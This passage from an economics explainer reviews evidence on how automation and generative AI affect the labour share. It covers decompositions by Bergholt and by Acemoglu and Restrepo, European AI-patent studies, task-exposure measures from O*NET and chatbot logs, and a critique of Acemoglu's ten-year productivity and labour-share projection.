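By this test, automation accounts for at least half of the movement in the US labour share at every horizon up to ten years, and for more than 80 per cent in the short run. Firms' market power comes second and matters most after 2009. Cheaper capital goods, if anything, raised the share, which implies that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital (σ) is below 1. The ranking holds when Bergholt and colleagues use the old accounting rules for software and other intellectual property.

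The test guarantees that automation lowers the share, because it requires pay and hours to fall while output rises. Bergholt and colleagues estimated how much of the share's movement came in such episodes. The test would miss automation that raises pay. In the worked example with plentiful capital, automation raised the average wage by 2.5 per cent, and the rules in the table would classify such a shock as more competition or better capital goods. The estimate therefore covers only the kind of automation that hurts workers most. The episodes they identified added little to total output.

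Bergholt and colleagues warn that their labels depend on the theory behind them. Offshoring, like automation, could raise output while lowering pay and hours. In a follow-up, *Understanding the Transatlantic Divide in Labor Income Shares*, Bergholt, Furlanetto and colleagues (2026) separated the two by dividing automation patents' share of all patents by imports' share of GDP. They assumed that automation raises this ratio and globalisation lowers it. Between 2001 and 2014 the US labour share fell by 6.2 per cent of its level, and they attribute 5.0 of that to automation and 0.7 to globalisation.

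The same study covers Germany, France, Italy and Spain from 1960 to 2023. The labour share there fell by about 10 per cent of its level between 1980 and 2000, then stopped falling just as the US decline accelerated.

| Change in the trend of the labour share, per cent of its level | Four European countries, 1981–2000 | Four European countries, 2001–2022 | United States, 2001–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
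| Total | −10.2 | +0.7 | −4.9 |
| Labour-saving technology, including offshoring | −2.8 | +1.8 | −6.5 |
| Bargaining power and labour supply | −7.3 | −2.4 | +1.2 |
| Other technology | +0.9 | +0.1 | +1.1 |
| Firms' market power | −1.1 | +1.2 | −0.7 |

Bergholt and colleagues conclude that weaker bargaining power and a growing labour supply caused most of Europe's decline. This is less certain than the US result, because when they leave Spain out, labour-saving technology accounts for 3.8 of an 8.7 per cent fall and labour-market changes for only 2.9. For the years after 2000, the contrast with the United States is large in every version of the analysis. Firms in Germany and France could buy much the same machines and software as American firms, yet the labour share there did not follow the American path. Averages over 36 countries, like the ILO's, do not show these differences.

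### Displacement and new tasks since 1947

Neither of these approaches shows how much new work appeared alongside automation. In their 2019 article, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated both new work and automation for the US private sector. They started with growth in the total wage bill per person and subtracted the parts that came from growth in GDP per person, shifts between industries with high and low labour shares, and changes in the relative cost of labour and capital. For the last part, they assumed a σ of 0.8. They interpreted what was left as a change in the mix of tasks that people and capital do.

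To divide this remainder into displacement and new tasks, they assumed that an industry does not automate and create new tasks within the same five years. They counted any fall in an industry's labour share beyond what costs can explain as displacement, and any such rise as new tasks. Suppose an industry loses 3 per cent of its demand for labour to automation over five years and gains 2 per cent from new tasks. Their method would record 1 per cent of displacement and no new tasks, so this assumption makes both estimates too low.

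| Contribution to growth of the wage bill per person, per cent a year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per person | 2.40 | 1.54 |
| Displacement | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| New tasks | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| Total growth, including small other effects | 2.5 | 1.33 |

There was plenty of automation in the forty years after the war, but new tasks raised the demand for labour almost exactly as much as displacement lowered it. After 1987 displacement outweighed new tasks by 0.35 per cent a year, which reduced the demand for labour by about 10 per cent in total. Faster displacement accounts for roughly two-thirds of the change between the periods, and slower creation of new tasks for the other third. In manufacturing, displacement lowered labour demand by about 30 per cent over the later period. However, slower growth in output per person explains nearly three-quarters of the slowdown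 in the growth of the total wage bill.

Acemoglu and Restrepo also describe an older case in which workers benefited from rapid mechanisation. As American farmers adopted horse-powered reapers and harvesters, labour's share of farm income fell from 33 per cent in 1850 to 17 per cent in 1870. Farming then made up about a third of the economy, but total demand for labour still rose because activity moved to industry, where labour's share was higher and grew from 47 per cent in 1850 to 55 per cent in 1890. The move from manufacturing to services since 1987 has not helped labour in this way, because labour's share is about the same in both sectors.

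The decomposition's weak point is that it measures displacement as a residual. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume competitive markets, in which only costs and tasks can change an industry's labour share. If firms gained market power, or unions lost it, the decomposition would also count the resulting fall in the share as displacement. Bergholt and colleagues found that market power mattered in the United States, particularly after 2009, so some of the 0.70 per cent a year probably did not come from automation. The timing is more convincing than the exact split, since the share was stable during an earlier period of heavy automation and fell only afterwards.

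### AI patents in European regions

The studies discussed so far infer technology from its supposed effects and do not single out AI. *AI innovation and the labor share in European regions* (Minniti, Prettner and Venturini, 2025) uses a direct measure, AI patents, for 273 regions, including those of the UK, from 2000 to 2017. It counts applications to the European Patent Office in fields such as machine learning and speech recognition, assigns them to the applicant's region, depreciates the accumulated stock by 15 per cent a year and divides the result by the number of workers.

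Minniti and colleagues compare each region with its own past and remove changes that affected all of Europe in the same year, so the result does not come simply from regions that always had a low labour share and many patents. Their regression also lets the labour share adjust gradually, closing about a fifth of any gap from its long-run level each year. They also check whether the result holds after controlling for output per worker, physical capital, research spending, other patents and manufacturing's share of jobs.

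In all these versions, more AI patents are associated with a lower labour share. Minniti and colleagues estimate that the share falls by 0.5 to 1.6 per cent for every doubling of AI innovation, and that AI's total effect between 2000 and 2017 was a fall of 0.09 to 0.31 percentage points, from an average share of 52 per cent. Patents in other digital technologies, and patents in general, are mostly associated with a higher labour share. This suggests that the AI estimate does not simply reflect how inventive a region is.

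The result is weaker in some places than these ranges suggest. Among the quarter of regions with the most AI patents, the estimate is slightly positive for the whole period and negative only for the years from 2010. The location of patents could also mislead, because companies often file patents from a head office and book profits there too, which lowers the region's labour share whether or not AI has replaced any workers. The largest estimated fall, up to 0.6 points, is in Ireland, where foreign multinationals book a great deal of profit.

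Venturini, Minniti and Prettner (2025) outline a second test that would help here in their May 2025 conference slides for *Unslicing the Pie*. It follows each region's labour share from the year the region began to produce AI patents. The published article, however, relies on the gradual-adjustment regression.

The two headline figures are also hard to reconcile. The figures for a doubling of AI patents are the estimated elasticities multiplied by 100, which is accurate for small changes but overstates the effect of a doubling. Calculated exactly, a doubling lowers the labour share by 0.35 to 1.1 per cent, or 0.18 to 0.57 percentage points. If the stock of AI patents had only doubled in 17 years, the total effect would still be about twice the published one. The discrepancy arises because Minniti and colleagues multiplied the elasticity by the absolute change in patents per worker, whereas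 an elasticity applies to a proportional change. Proportional changes can also mislead, since a region that goes from one patent to four has quadrupled its stock without inventing much. The study is therefore much stronger evidence of a negative relationship than of any particular total effect.

The totals have changed since the working paper, *Unslicing the pie* (Minniti, Prettner and Venturini, 2024), which reported a fall of 0.7 to 1.6 per cent per doubling and a total effect of 0.20 to 0.46 points. The published article takes its lower bound from a version of the regression that divides patents by value added instead of by the number of workers. Its upper elasticity is still 1.6, but the corresponding total is a third smaller, so Minniti and colleagues must have changed the conversion into points or the data behind it.

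Minniti and colleagues also changed their account of who lost between the working paper and the article. Using data for 2010 to 2017, they estimate that doubling AI innovation is associated with a fall of 3.1 per cent in the income share of highly educated workers, 3.3 per cent for the middle group and 2.1 per cent for the least educated. In the working paper, highly educated workers lost both pay and jobs. In the article, AI patents have no clear relation to employment in the top two groups, so they conclude that slower pay growth explains the loss. The least educated group gained a little employment.

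The gap between the most and least educated is only about as large as its margin of error. Minniti and colleagues also estimated regional pay by education from national figures and each region's mix of industries. Still, a follow-up by Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2026) finds an effect in the same direction, with AI innovation reducing the wage costs of highly educated workers relative to those of the least educated by nearly 7 per cent on average.

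Venturini, in *AI Innovation and the Labour Share*, calls the effect so far "quantitatively modest" and distinguishes inventing AI from adopting it. A region can use AI heavily without holding any patents, and a patent can go unused. The data end in 2017, when patenting related to large language models began, so they don't cover generative AI.

### What generative AI would have to share with the past

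The most important condition for the ILO's claim to apply is that generative AI resembles earlier technologies in its mix of automation and other kinds of progress. In the ILO's figures, each 1 per cent rise in output per hour came with a labour share about 0.15 of a percentage point lower. In the worked example of pure automation with plentiful capital, the share fell by 4 percentage points while output per hour rose by 10 per cent, or 0.4 of a point for each 1 per cent. Unless past automation saved far more than the 30 per cent assumed in that example, much of the progress in the ILO's sample probably either was not automation or came with new work for people.

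If generative AI raises output per hour by 10 per cent, the effect on the labour share depends on how it does so. If its mix of automation and other effects is like that of the average technology from 2003 to 2019, the labour share falls by about 1.5 points, nearly as much as the global share fell between 2004 and 2024. If it is mostly automation of the kind in the example, the share falls by about 4 points. If it mainly speeds people up at work they continue to do, the share hardly changes. The historical estimate is for the first case and does not show which case applies to generative AI. It also comes from shocks of about 2 per cent, so applying it to a 10 per cent rise is an extrapolation.

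An economist looking back in 1987 over forty years of American data would have seen a great deal of automation but little change in the balance between displacement and new tasks. They could reasonably have forecast a stable labour share, but that forecast would have been wrong. The past thirty years are a better guide to the next ten than those forty only if the creation of new tasks stays as weak as it has been, and generative AI could either speed it up or slow it further.

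AI's effect on the labour share also depends on how people spend the money it saves them. Nineteenth-century Americans spent their gains from cheaper food on factory goods, which took a lot of labour to make. If people spend the savings from cheaper legal or office services on care and restaurant meals, workers will get a good part of the money back, but they will get very little if it goes on housing, where almost all the income goes to owners.

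The institutions that affect pay would also have to be alike. The European and American paths after 2000 differ so much that a single average response cannot be right for both. A country with strong collective bargaining may see a smaller or later fall than the 36-country average implies.

Finally, firms mostly bought earlier automation as machines, which they owned and which counted as capital in the country where they were installed. They often buy generative AI as a service, frequently from a foreign company. In the worked example, AI does 4 of every 100 dollars' worth of work. If domestic owners supply the AI, labour receives 56 of 100 dollars. If the 4 dollars go to a supplier abroad, they drop out of the country's value added, and labour receives 56 of 96 dollars, or 58.3 per cent. The measured labour share then falls by 1.7 points instead of 4, although workers have lost the same tasks.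 The 4 dollars become income in the supplier's country, mostly as profit. The European patent study measures the effect in regions that invent AI, so it is a poor guide to regions that only buy it.

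## How exposure to generative AI is measured

Forecasts of how generative AI will affect the labour share usually start by estimating what economists call exposure. This is the share of an occupation's or industry's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them.

### From a list of tasks to a share of value added

Most researchers start with O*NET, a US government database that breaks about a thousand occupations into some 19,000 tasks, such as cashing cheques for a casino's customers or watching a computer system for faults. People or a language model rate each task's exposure to generative AI by a written rule. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' ratings, often with more weight on the important tasks. For an industry or a country, researchers average the occupations' scores, weighting each by the number of people in the occupation or by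 their pay.

Suppose a firm employs clerks, managers and cleaners, and AI could do 60 per cent of the clerks' tasks, 30 per cent of the managers' and none of the cleaners'.

| | Share of wage bill | Tasks exposed | Exposed part of wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Managers | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Cleaners | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Whole firm | 100% | | 39% |

If the labour share is 60 per cent, pay for the exposed tasks is 0.39 × 60, or about 23 per cent of value added. The rest is pay for unexposed tasks and income that already goes to capital.

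The result depends on how occupations are weighted. If clerks are 50 per cent of the staff, managers 15 and cleaners 35, weighting by headcount gives 34.5 per cent, compared with 39 when weighting by pay. Headlines often report the share of workers in occupations with more than half their tasks exposed, which here means all the clerks, or 50 per cent of the staff. Pay is the right weight for the labour share, because the question is how much labour income depends on the exposed tasks. The 39 per cent still rests on the assumption that a clerk's pay divides evenly over the tasks on the list. No representative survey records how many hours workers spend on each O*NET task.

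### The rating rule and the raters

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) introduced the rule that many later studies use or adapt. A task is directly exposed if a chatbot could at least halve the time a person needs for it, with no loss of quality. If a chatbot alone could not do that but software built around it could, the task belongs to a second category. Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, combined the two categories into three scores. If an occupation has ten tasks, of which two are directly exposed and four need the extra software, the narrowest score, α, counts only the two and is 20 per cent. The middle score, β, also counts the four at half weight and is 40 per cent. The widest, ζ, counts all six in full and is 60 per cent.

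"GPTs are GPTs" found about 15 per cent of tasks in the United States exposed on the narrow score and 47 to 56 per cent on the widest. On the middle score, 80 per cent of workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed and 19 per cent had at least half. The share with at least half falls to 3 per cent if people have only a chatbot and rises to 49 per cent if all the extra software built on the models exists. Better-paid occupations were more exposed on average, so weighting by pay tends to raise total exposure.

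The raters were the researchers themselves, contractors who had reviewed language models' answers for OpenAI, and GPT-4. The human raters knew the technology well but had little experience of most of the jobs. They agreed with GPT-4 on 81 per cent of tasks on the narrow score, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. Two raters who each marked 15 per cent of tasks as exposed at random would agree on about 75 per cent of them, mostly because both marked the same tasks "not exposed".

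Many later studies use a language model to do the rating. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of model matters. They gave nine models from three companies the same rule and the same 1,100 combinations of task and occupation group, and weighted the ratings by how important British workers considered each task in their own job. The models largely agreed on which jobs are more exposed, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.92, where 1 would mean the same order. But the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1 per cent to 38 per cent, depending on the model. Raising the time saving required by the rule from 25 to 50 per cent also hardly changed the order of jobs, but it reduced the share above 0.5 from 29 to 4 per cent.

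Counting jobs above a cut-off exaggerates the disagreement, since a small change in scores can push many jobs across the line. The average score varied less, from 0.29 to 0.46. With a labour share of 60 per cent, and if pay did not vary with exposure, that would still correspond to between 17 and 28 per cent of value added. A study that compares more exposed occupations with less exposed ones needs only the ranking of jobs. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, for instance, describes a study of unemployment whose broad conclusions held with several measures. A forecast of the labour share needs the level of exposure, on which the raters disagree. Averaging over many models does not solve this, because they have probably learned from much of the same writing about AI and jobs and may all make the same mistake.

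### Exposure around the world

Most exposure scores use American task descriptions. In *Generative AI and Jobs*, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) based the ILO's index on the 29,753 tasks in the Polish occupational classification, which maps onto the international one. They surveyed 1,640 workers and combined the answers with expert reviews and AI modelling. They asked whether AI could do a task in a person's place, whereas Eloundou and colleagues asked whether it could halve the time the task takes.

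In May 2025 the ILO combined this index with survey data from 113 countries and estimated that 16.3 per cent of the world's workers are in occupations with medium exposure and 7.5 per cent in occupations with high exposure, where AI could automate most tasks. The other 76.2 per cent have little or no exposure. High exposure is most common in high-skill occupations, where it affects 13.1 per cent of workers, including accountants and software developers. In medium-skill occupations it affects 12.3 per cent, including office clerks and contact-centre salespeople. Elementary and farming occupations, which employ about 40 per cent of the world's workers, are almost entirely unexposed.

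These percentages count workers in exposed occupations, so they cannot replace the 39 per cent in the example, which is the tasks' share of pay. Workers in exposed occupations probably earn more than farmers and labourers, so their share of the world's labour income is likely larger than their 23.8 per cent share of jobs. The ILO's figure does not contradict the 80 per cent that Eloundou and colleagues found, which covers only the United States and includes anyone for whom AI could speed up a tenth of the job.

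*Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), a follow-up by ILO and World Bank economists, covers 135 countries with about two-thirds of global employment, according to the ILO. The economists find that about 32 per cent of jobs in high-income countries are exposed, against 15 per cent in low-income countries. Most of the difference comes from jobs that AI could automate, such as clerical work, which are rarer in low-income countries. The share of jobs where AI would mainly help the worker is similar everywhere.

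Even the 15 per cent is probably too high. Using skills surveys from 46 countries, Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler show that people in poorer countries do fewer analytical tasks than people with the same job title in richer ones, so a score that assumes the same tasks everywhere overstates what AI could do in poorer countries. Even in low-income countries, most workers in automatable jobs are online, but many of those whom AI could help are not, so displacement may come before productivity gains. These differences would have only a limited effect on the global labour share, because rich countries produce much of the world's output.

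### How well the scores predict use

Since 2025 researchers have been able to check the scores against what workers do. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 14,000 US workers in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026 for *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* They showed each worker the ten most important tasks of their occupation and asked which they did and which they regularly used generative AI for. By May 2026, 45 per cent of workers used generative AI in their job.

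Bick and colleagues compared generative AI use in each occupation with six exposure scores. Three are from Eloundou and colleagues. Edward Felten and colleagues, Michael Webb, and Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues published the other three between 2018 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

| What the score measures | Differences in use between occupations that it explains |
|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to a chatbot alone (α) | 5% |
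| The same, plus half of those that need extra software (β) | 40% |
| All tasks exposed with extra software (ζ) | 50% |
| AI progress in the abilities a job requires (Felten) | 53% |
| Overlap between a job's tasks and AI patents (Webb) | 23% |
| Suitability of the job for machine learning (Brynjolfsson) | 0.6% |

The best scores explain about half of the differences between occupations. One of them predates generative AI, which suggests that the scores partly just identify office work. Henseke and colleagues also point out that exposure is hard to separate from whether people can do a job from home.

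The scores are much less informative about individual workers. Occupation explains only 18 per cent of the differences in use between workers, and the two best scores explain 8 to 9 per cent. People who do the same task often differ in whether they use AI for it, and at most 70 per cent of them use it for any given task. So a rating of 1 for a task is a poor guide to how much of that task AI does today.

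The largest gaps between predicted and actual AI use are in clerical work. Based on the widest exposure measure, 54 per cent of receptionists would be expected to use AI, but only 8 per cent do. For medical secretaries the figures are 61 and 17 per cent, and for bank tellers 52 and 18. Bick and colleagues suggest that fixed procedures, rules on confidential data and limited technical skills keep these workers from using AI.

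Clerks may also report low use because AI does their tasks without their using it, an explanation that matters more for the labour share. For example, a clinic might buy software that answers the phone and books appointments, which the receptionist never uses. A survey that asks workers about their own use would miss this, and a survey of employed people would also miss receptionists who had lost their jobs to the software. Low use among clerks is therefore weak evidence that AI will not affect clerical work.

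### What conversation logs add

AI companies can also measure exposure from their own records. Anthropic (2026), which makes the chatbot Claude, uses software to match conversations to O*NET tasks, and calls the share of an occupation's tasks that people already do with Claude "observed exposure". It also asked users how much of their work AI could do entirely on its own, and linked about 9,700 users' answers to their usage. Their estimates were higher than observed exposure but lower than the theoretical scores. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. But about 30 per cent of these users worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 per cent of US employees, and all of them used Claude regularly.

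Exposure scores based on usage logs reflect both what AI can do and who subscribes. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that computing and mathematical tasks make up 32 per cent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 per cent of business use. Food preparation workers are 8.8 per cent of US employees but account for 0.7 per cent of conversations. When Yin and Ogut replaced consumer data with business data in an otherwise identical analysis, the estimated effect of exposure on employment changed sign.

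Matching conversations to tasks is also difficult because the user's occupation is unknown. According to Bick and colleagues, more than 15 per cent of ChatGPT conversations are classified as "edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4 per cent of workers are in occupations that list this task. Most people who edit do so as part of other work, such as preparing a legal brief or a sales report. Bick and colleagues also compared their survey with logs from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, and no two of these four sources had a correlation above 0.4 across tasks.

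Some researchers combine theoretical scores with usage data by multiplying or averaging them. The combined scores may be useful for ranking occupations, but *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) warns against treating them as independent evidence of adoption, because they include the theoretical score.

### Separating automation from augmentation

The ILO's index indirectly distinguishes tasks that AI would take over from tasks where it would help a worker, which Eloundou and colleagues did not try to do. It uses the average score of an occupation's tasks and how much the scores vary. Suppose two occupations both average 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one, every task scores about 0.5, while in the other, half the tasks score 0.9 and half score 0.1. The second occupation still needs a person for the tasks that AI cannot do, so the index treats high variation as a sign of augmentation. Occupations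 with a high average and little variation are the most likely to be automated.

This is a sensible way to judge whether a job will survive, but it is less useful for the labour share, which can fall even if nobody loses a job. If AI takes over the half of the second occupation's tasks that score 0.9, the workers may keep their jobs and spend their time on the remaining tasks, but capital now does half of their old work. An occupation that the index places on the augmentation side can therefore contribute substantially to a fall in the labour share.

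Anthropic classifies conversations instead of occupations. It counts a conversation as automated if the user hands over a task with little further input, and as augmented if the user and Claude work on the task together. In November 2025, it classified 52 per cent of Claude.ai conversations as augmented and 45 per cent as automated. Automated conversations had been more common in its previous report. In February 2026, the augmented share was slightly higher than in November.

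These labels depend heavily on the product. The typical blog post takes 13 rounds in a chat with Claude but a single request in Claude Code, a tool that works more independently, even though the software writes the post in both cases. A user who gives detailed feedback may also be doing work that a firm would once have paid someone else to do. Because logs record only people who use AI, Yin and Ogut argue that they capture help for those users better than the replacement of anyone else.

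Exposure also changes over time, because firms rewrite jobs. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used a language model to rate the tasks in 9.4 million US job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. Average exposure fell during 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023, a shift in hiring towards less exposed jobs accounted for 52 per cent of the decline, and changes in the tasks within similar jobs accounted for 39.5 per cent. Measured exposure falls when firms drop a task from an advertisement because AI now does it, so a falling score can mean that AI is taking over work, or only that firms are hiring for different work.

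### What exposure leaves out

In the example, tasks worth 23 per cent of value added are exposed. If nobody uses AI, the labour share stays at 60 per cent. If the clerks and managers use AI to do all the exposed tasks faster, the labour share hardly changes. If AI takes over half of these tasks outright, and each task keeps its share of spending, the labour share falls to about 48 per cent. New work for people could raise it again. The exposure score is the same in every case, so a forecast of the labour share also requires knowing how much AI is used, whether it assists or replaces workers, how spending on each task changes, and how much new work there is for people.

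Most exposed tasks are still done mainly without AI. More workers are using it, but the hours users spend on it at work have been flat since late 2024. Bick and colleagues find that workers who have used it for at least six months use it for about 0.4 more tasks than newer users with similar jobs, which suggests use will spread further within jobs as people gain experience.

**Cost saving.** The usual rating rule covers a worker's time but not the cost of software, checking and reorganisation. If AI halves a 30-minute task for a clerk who earns 30 dollars an hour, the firm saves 7.50 dollars minus those costs. The price of AI also varies with the work. In Anthropic's data, work conversations that match the best-paid third of occupations use about twice as much computing as those that match the worst-paid third.

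Bick and colleagues make a rough estimate of the extra output from AI by multiplying a task's share of all work by the share of workers who use AI for it and by how much more productive it makes them. If a task takes up 2 per cent of work, and half the workers use AI for it and become 40 per cent more productive, output rises by 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.4 per cent. The calculation does not include wages or profits, so it does not show who receives the gain.

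Eloundou and colleagues count a task as exposed if AI saves at least half the time it takes, so the 39 per cent of the wage bill in the example corresponds to a saving of between 19.5 and 39 per cent of paid time. People may still have to do up to half the work, which is likely to include checking the result. The firm could leave this work to the same clerks, give it to fewer or lower-paid clerks, or pass it to a manager, and the wage bill would differ in each case.

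If customers buy only a little more of the firm's service when its price falls, the time saved will probably lead the firm to employ fewer clerks. If they buy much more, the firm may need as many clerks as before, or more. The wage bills of two industries with the same exposure score can therefore move in opposite directions.

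## Ten-year projections built from exposed tasks

An economist who turns an exposure score into a forecast has to estimate how many of the exposed tasks firms will hand to AI by a given date and how much they will save on each. Acemoglu (2024) did this for the United States over ten years in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, and others have since copied or disputed the method in several projections. Acemoglu projected that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over the decade and the capital share by about 0.31 of a percentage point. A year earlier, the investment bank Goldman Sachs had forecast that AI would add 1.5 percentage points to annual US productivity growth.

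### Four numbers and their product

Acemoglu's productivity figure is the product of four numbers.

| Step | Figure | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US pay that goes to tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 20% of pay |
| Part of those tasks that firms can profitably give to AI within ten years | 23% | 4.6% of pay |
| Labour cost that AI saves on them | 27% | 1.24% of pay |
| Labour's share of costs in the exposed industries | 53.5% | 0.66% of all costs |

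The 20 per cent comes from task ratings that Eloundou and colleagues produced with GPT-4. Acemoglu used a version that grades, in steps of a quarter, how much of each task AI and the software built on it could do. He counted a task as exposed only if its grade was above one half, which was true of 4,089 of about 19,000 tasks. He then weighted occupations by their pay to get the 20 per cent.

For the second step, Acemoglu needed to know how many of these tasks would be worth giving to AI. The only estimate available was for computer vision, software that recognises images. Maja Svanberg and colleagues had compared its costs and benefits and found that firms could profitably automate 23 per cent of the tasks exposed to it within ten years. Acemoglu applied this figure to every exposed task, including writing and customer service, and acknowledged that the figure might differ for other kinds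 of AI. It could well be higher, because a factory that wants cameras to inspect its products usually has to pay for a system trained on them, while a law firm can subscribe to the same chatbot as everyone else.

The 27 per cent is the average of the results of two experiments. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave office workers short writing tasks, such as press releases, and found that those with ChatGPT finished 40 per cent faster. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that customer-service staff worked about 14 per cent faster with an AI assistant. Acemoglu treats the time saved as labour cost saved. In a third experiment, Sida Peng and colleagues found that programmers finished a task 56 per cent faster with an AI tool, but Acemoglu left this result out of the main estimate because the tool had been trained so thoroughly on that sort of task. All three experiments used systems much weaker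 than those on sale in 2026.

The last step converts the saving on labour costs into a saving on total costs. In the industries where exposed tasks are common, labour costs make up 53.5 per cent of value added, so a 27 per cent saving on labour costs cuts total costs by 14.4 per cent.

Acemoglu suspects that even 0.66 per cent is too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. He calls a task easy if success can be measured reliably and depends in a simple way on what one does, as in boiling an egg. Diagnosing a persistent cough is hard, because the cause depends on many circumstances and there is no large record of correct diagnoses to learn from. Acemoglu's research assistant sorted 500 tasks by hand and trained an algorithm to sort the rest, which put 73 per cent of the pay for exposed tasks in the easy group. For the hard group, Acemoglu assumed a labour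 saving of 7 per cent, half of what the customer-service staff achieved, which lowers the ten-year gain to 0.53 per cent. The 7 per cent does not come from an experiment, and AI systems have become much better at hard tasks since 2024.

### Hulten's theorem

Acemoglu can multiply these numbers because of a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978:

productivity gain = sum over all tasks of (the task's share of GDP × the cost saving on it)

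Suppose firms spend 2 per cent of GDP on payroll work, and new software makes each payslip 10 per cent cheaper. By the theorem, the economy can then produce 0.2 per cent more with the same labour and capital. Firms will also respond to the software, perhaps by moving clerks to other work or buying more of the services that have become cheaper, and these changes will alter prices elsewhere. The theorem leaves out these effects because firms in a competitive economy have already arranged their resources as well as they can, so a small rearrangement gains them almost nothing beyond the direct saving.

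The calculation is valid only with competitive markets, constant returns to scale and small changes. If the cost of a task falls by nine-tenths, its share of GDP also changes, so using the original share gives the wrong answer. When the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is below 1, the task's share shrinks as it gets cheaper, so multiplying the original share by the cost saving overstates the gain. For tasks worth a few per cent of GDP and savings of about a quarter, the error is small.

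The theorem also holds whether AI takes over a task or makes the person doing it faster, so Acemoglu could use experiments that measured speed and could not separate the two. But the labour share depends on which one happens. The 0.66 per cent therefore does not show how the share would change, and Acemoglu needed a second model to estimate who receives the gain.

### From productivity to the labour share

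Higher productivity makes investment more attractive, so GDP grows by more than productivity does:

GDP growth = productivity gain + capital share × growth of the capital stock

If capital grows in step with output, GDP rises by 0.66 ÷ 0.57, or 1.16 per cent, where 0.57 is labour's share of income in US private business. Acemoglu then estimates the effect on the labour share with a fuller model that he and Restrepo built to study earlier automation, with 500 groups of workers and a fixed return on capital. In this model GDP rises by 1.56 per cent and the average wage by 1.01 per cent. Because wages grow 0.55 percentage points less than output, the labour share falls by 0.57 × 0.55, or 0.31 points.

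The same calculation for the version with hard tasks gives a larger fall in the labour share, of about 0.36 points. GDP rises by 1.40 per cent and the average wage by only 0.77 per cent. AI takes over the same tasks in both versions but saves less money in the second, so the productivity effect that supports wages is smaller.

A change of this size would be almost impossible to see in the data, because even the slowest recent decline among Karabarbounis's six measures of the US labour share was 1.8 percentage points a decade.

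The projected shift is small mainly because few tasks move from labour to capital. As long as σ is no higher than 1, labour can lose at most the pay for those tasks. That pay is 4.6 per cent of the wage bill, and the wage bill is 57 per cent of income, so the labour share can fall by at most about 2.6 percentage points. Better or cheaper AI would not raise this limit unless it also took over more tasks.

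Still, 0.31 is only about an eighth of that limit. For this part of the paper, Acemoglu assumes that AI completely takes over all the affected tasks. With the paper's σ of 0.5, the basic task model then implies a fall of about 2.3 points. The paper's wage results show that the difference between the two estimates comes from ripple effects, in which displaced workers compete for other people's tasks. The wage equation takes GDP growth, subtracts the share of tasks that workers lose, and divides by σ. That gives (1.56 − 4.62) ÷ 0.5, a fall of 6.1 per cent in the average wage, which Acemoglu reports as the direct effect. After ripple effects, the average wage is 1.0 per cent higher than before.

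Ripple effects pass losses from one group of workers to another, so they seem unlikely to turn an average loss into a gain. For the wage to rise by 1 per cent in the same equation, GDP would have to grow by about 5.1 per cent, with far more investment than Acemoglu's figures allow for. Output would then grow by about 4 percentage points more than pay, and the labour share would fall by 2.3 points.

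The published 0.31 is therefore low for these inputs. It would be consistent with AI taking over roughly a seventh of the affected work in ten years and helping people with the rest. That is possible, since the exposure ratings do not distinguish between work AI would take over and work it would help people do. If AI took over all of the affected work, the labour share would fall by more in ten years than the global share fell between 2004 and 2024 by the ILO's estimate.

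### The step that matters most

Doubling any of the four numbers doubles the estimated productivity gain. The paper's own checks do not support Acemoglu's claim that only a larger share of affected tasks would make a sizeable difference. Raising the 23 per cent to 30 lifts the ten-year gain to about 0.9 per cent, and so does including the programming experiment, which raises the average labour saving from 27 to 36 per cent.

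The labour share depends much more on how many tasks AI takes over than on the cost saving, so the result depends mostly on the assumption that firms will find it worthwhile to give AI only 23 per cent of the exposed tasks. That figure comes from a study of a different technology. If firms found it worthwhile to give AI every exposed task, the pay at stake would be about 11 per cent of income instead of 2.6 per cent.

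Acemoglu also warns that the 23 per cent may be too high, because fewer than 1.5 per cent of US firms had invested in AI in 2019 and companies can take decades to reorganise around a new technology. Low adoption is now a weaker reason, since Bick and colleagues found that nearly half of US workers use generative AI in their jobs. But the concern about slow reorganisation still holds, because people do most exposed tasks mainly without generative AI.

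Acemoglu leaves new tasks out of the projection, mainly because they are hard to measure and he does not expect many useful ones to appear quickly. He argues that AI companies are concentrating on automation and on making money from personal data. Either estimate, 0.31 or 2.3 points, is therefore the loss before any new work makes up for it.

### The International Monetary Fund's model for Britain

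*AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), reports much larger shifts, but over a longer period. It compares the British economy of 2014 with a simulated one in 2048, after AI has spread. It builds on the same kind of task model as Acemoglu but assumes that each task keeps its share of spending, so the capital share equals the share of tasks that capital does.

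In their first version, they assume that AI raises the capital share by 5.5 points. This is the rise they attribute to the years from 1980 to 2014, when earlier automation spread, and using it for AI lets them compare the effects of the two on inequality. They also assume that people would cost 30 per cent more than capital at the tasks capital takes over. Output then rises by 10.6 per cent but the average wage by only 0.2 per cent, because capital is limited in this model and its owners therefore receive nearly all of the extra income.

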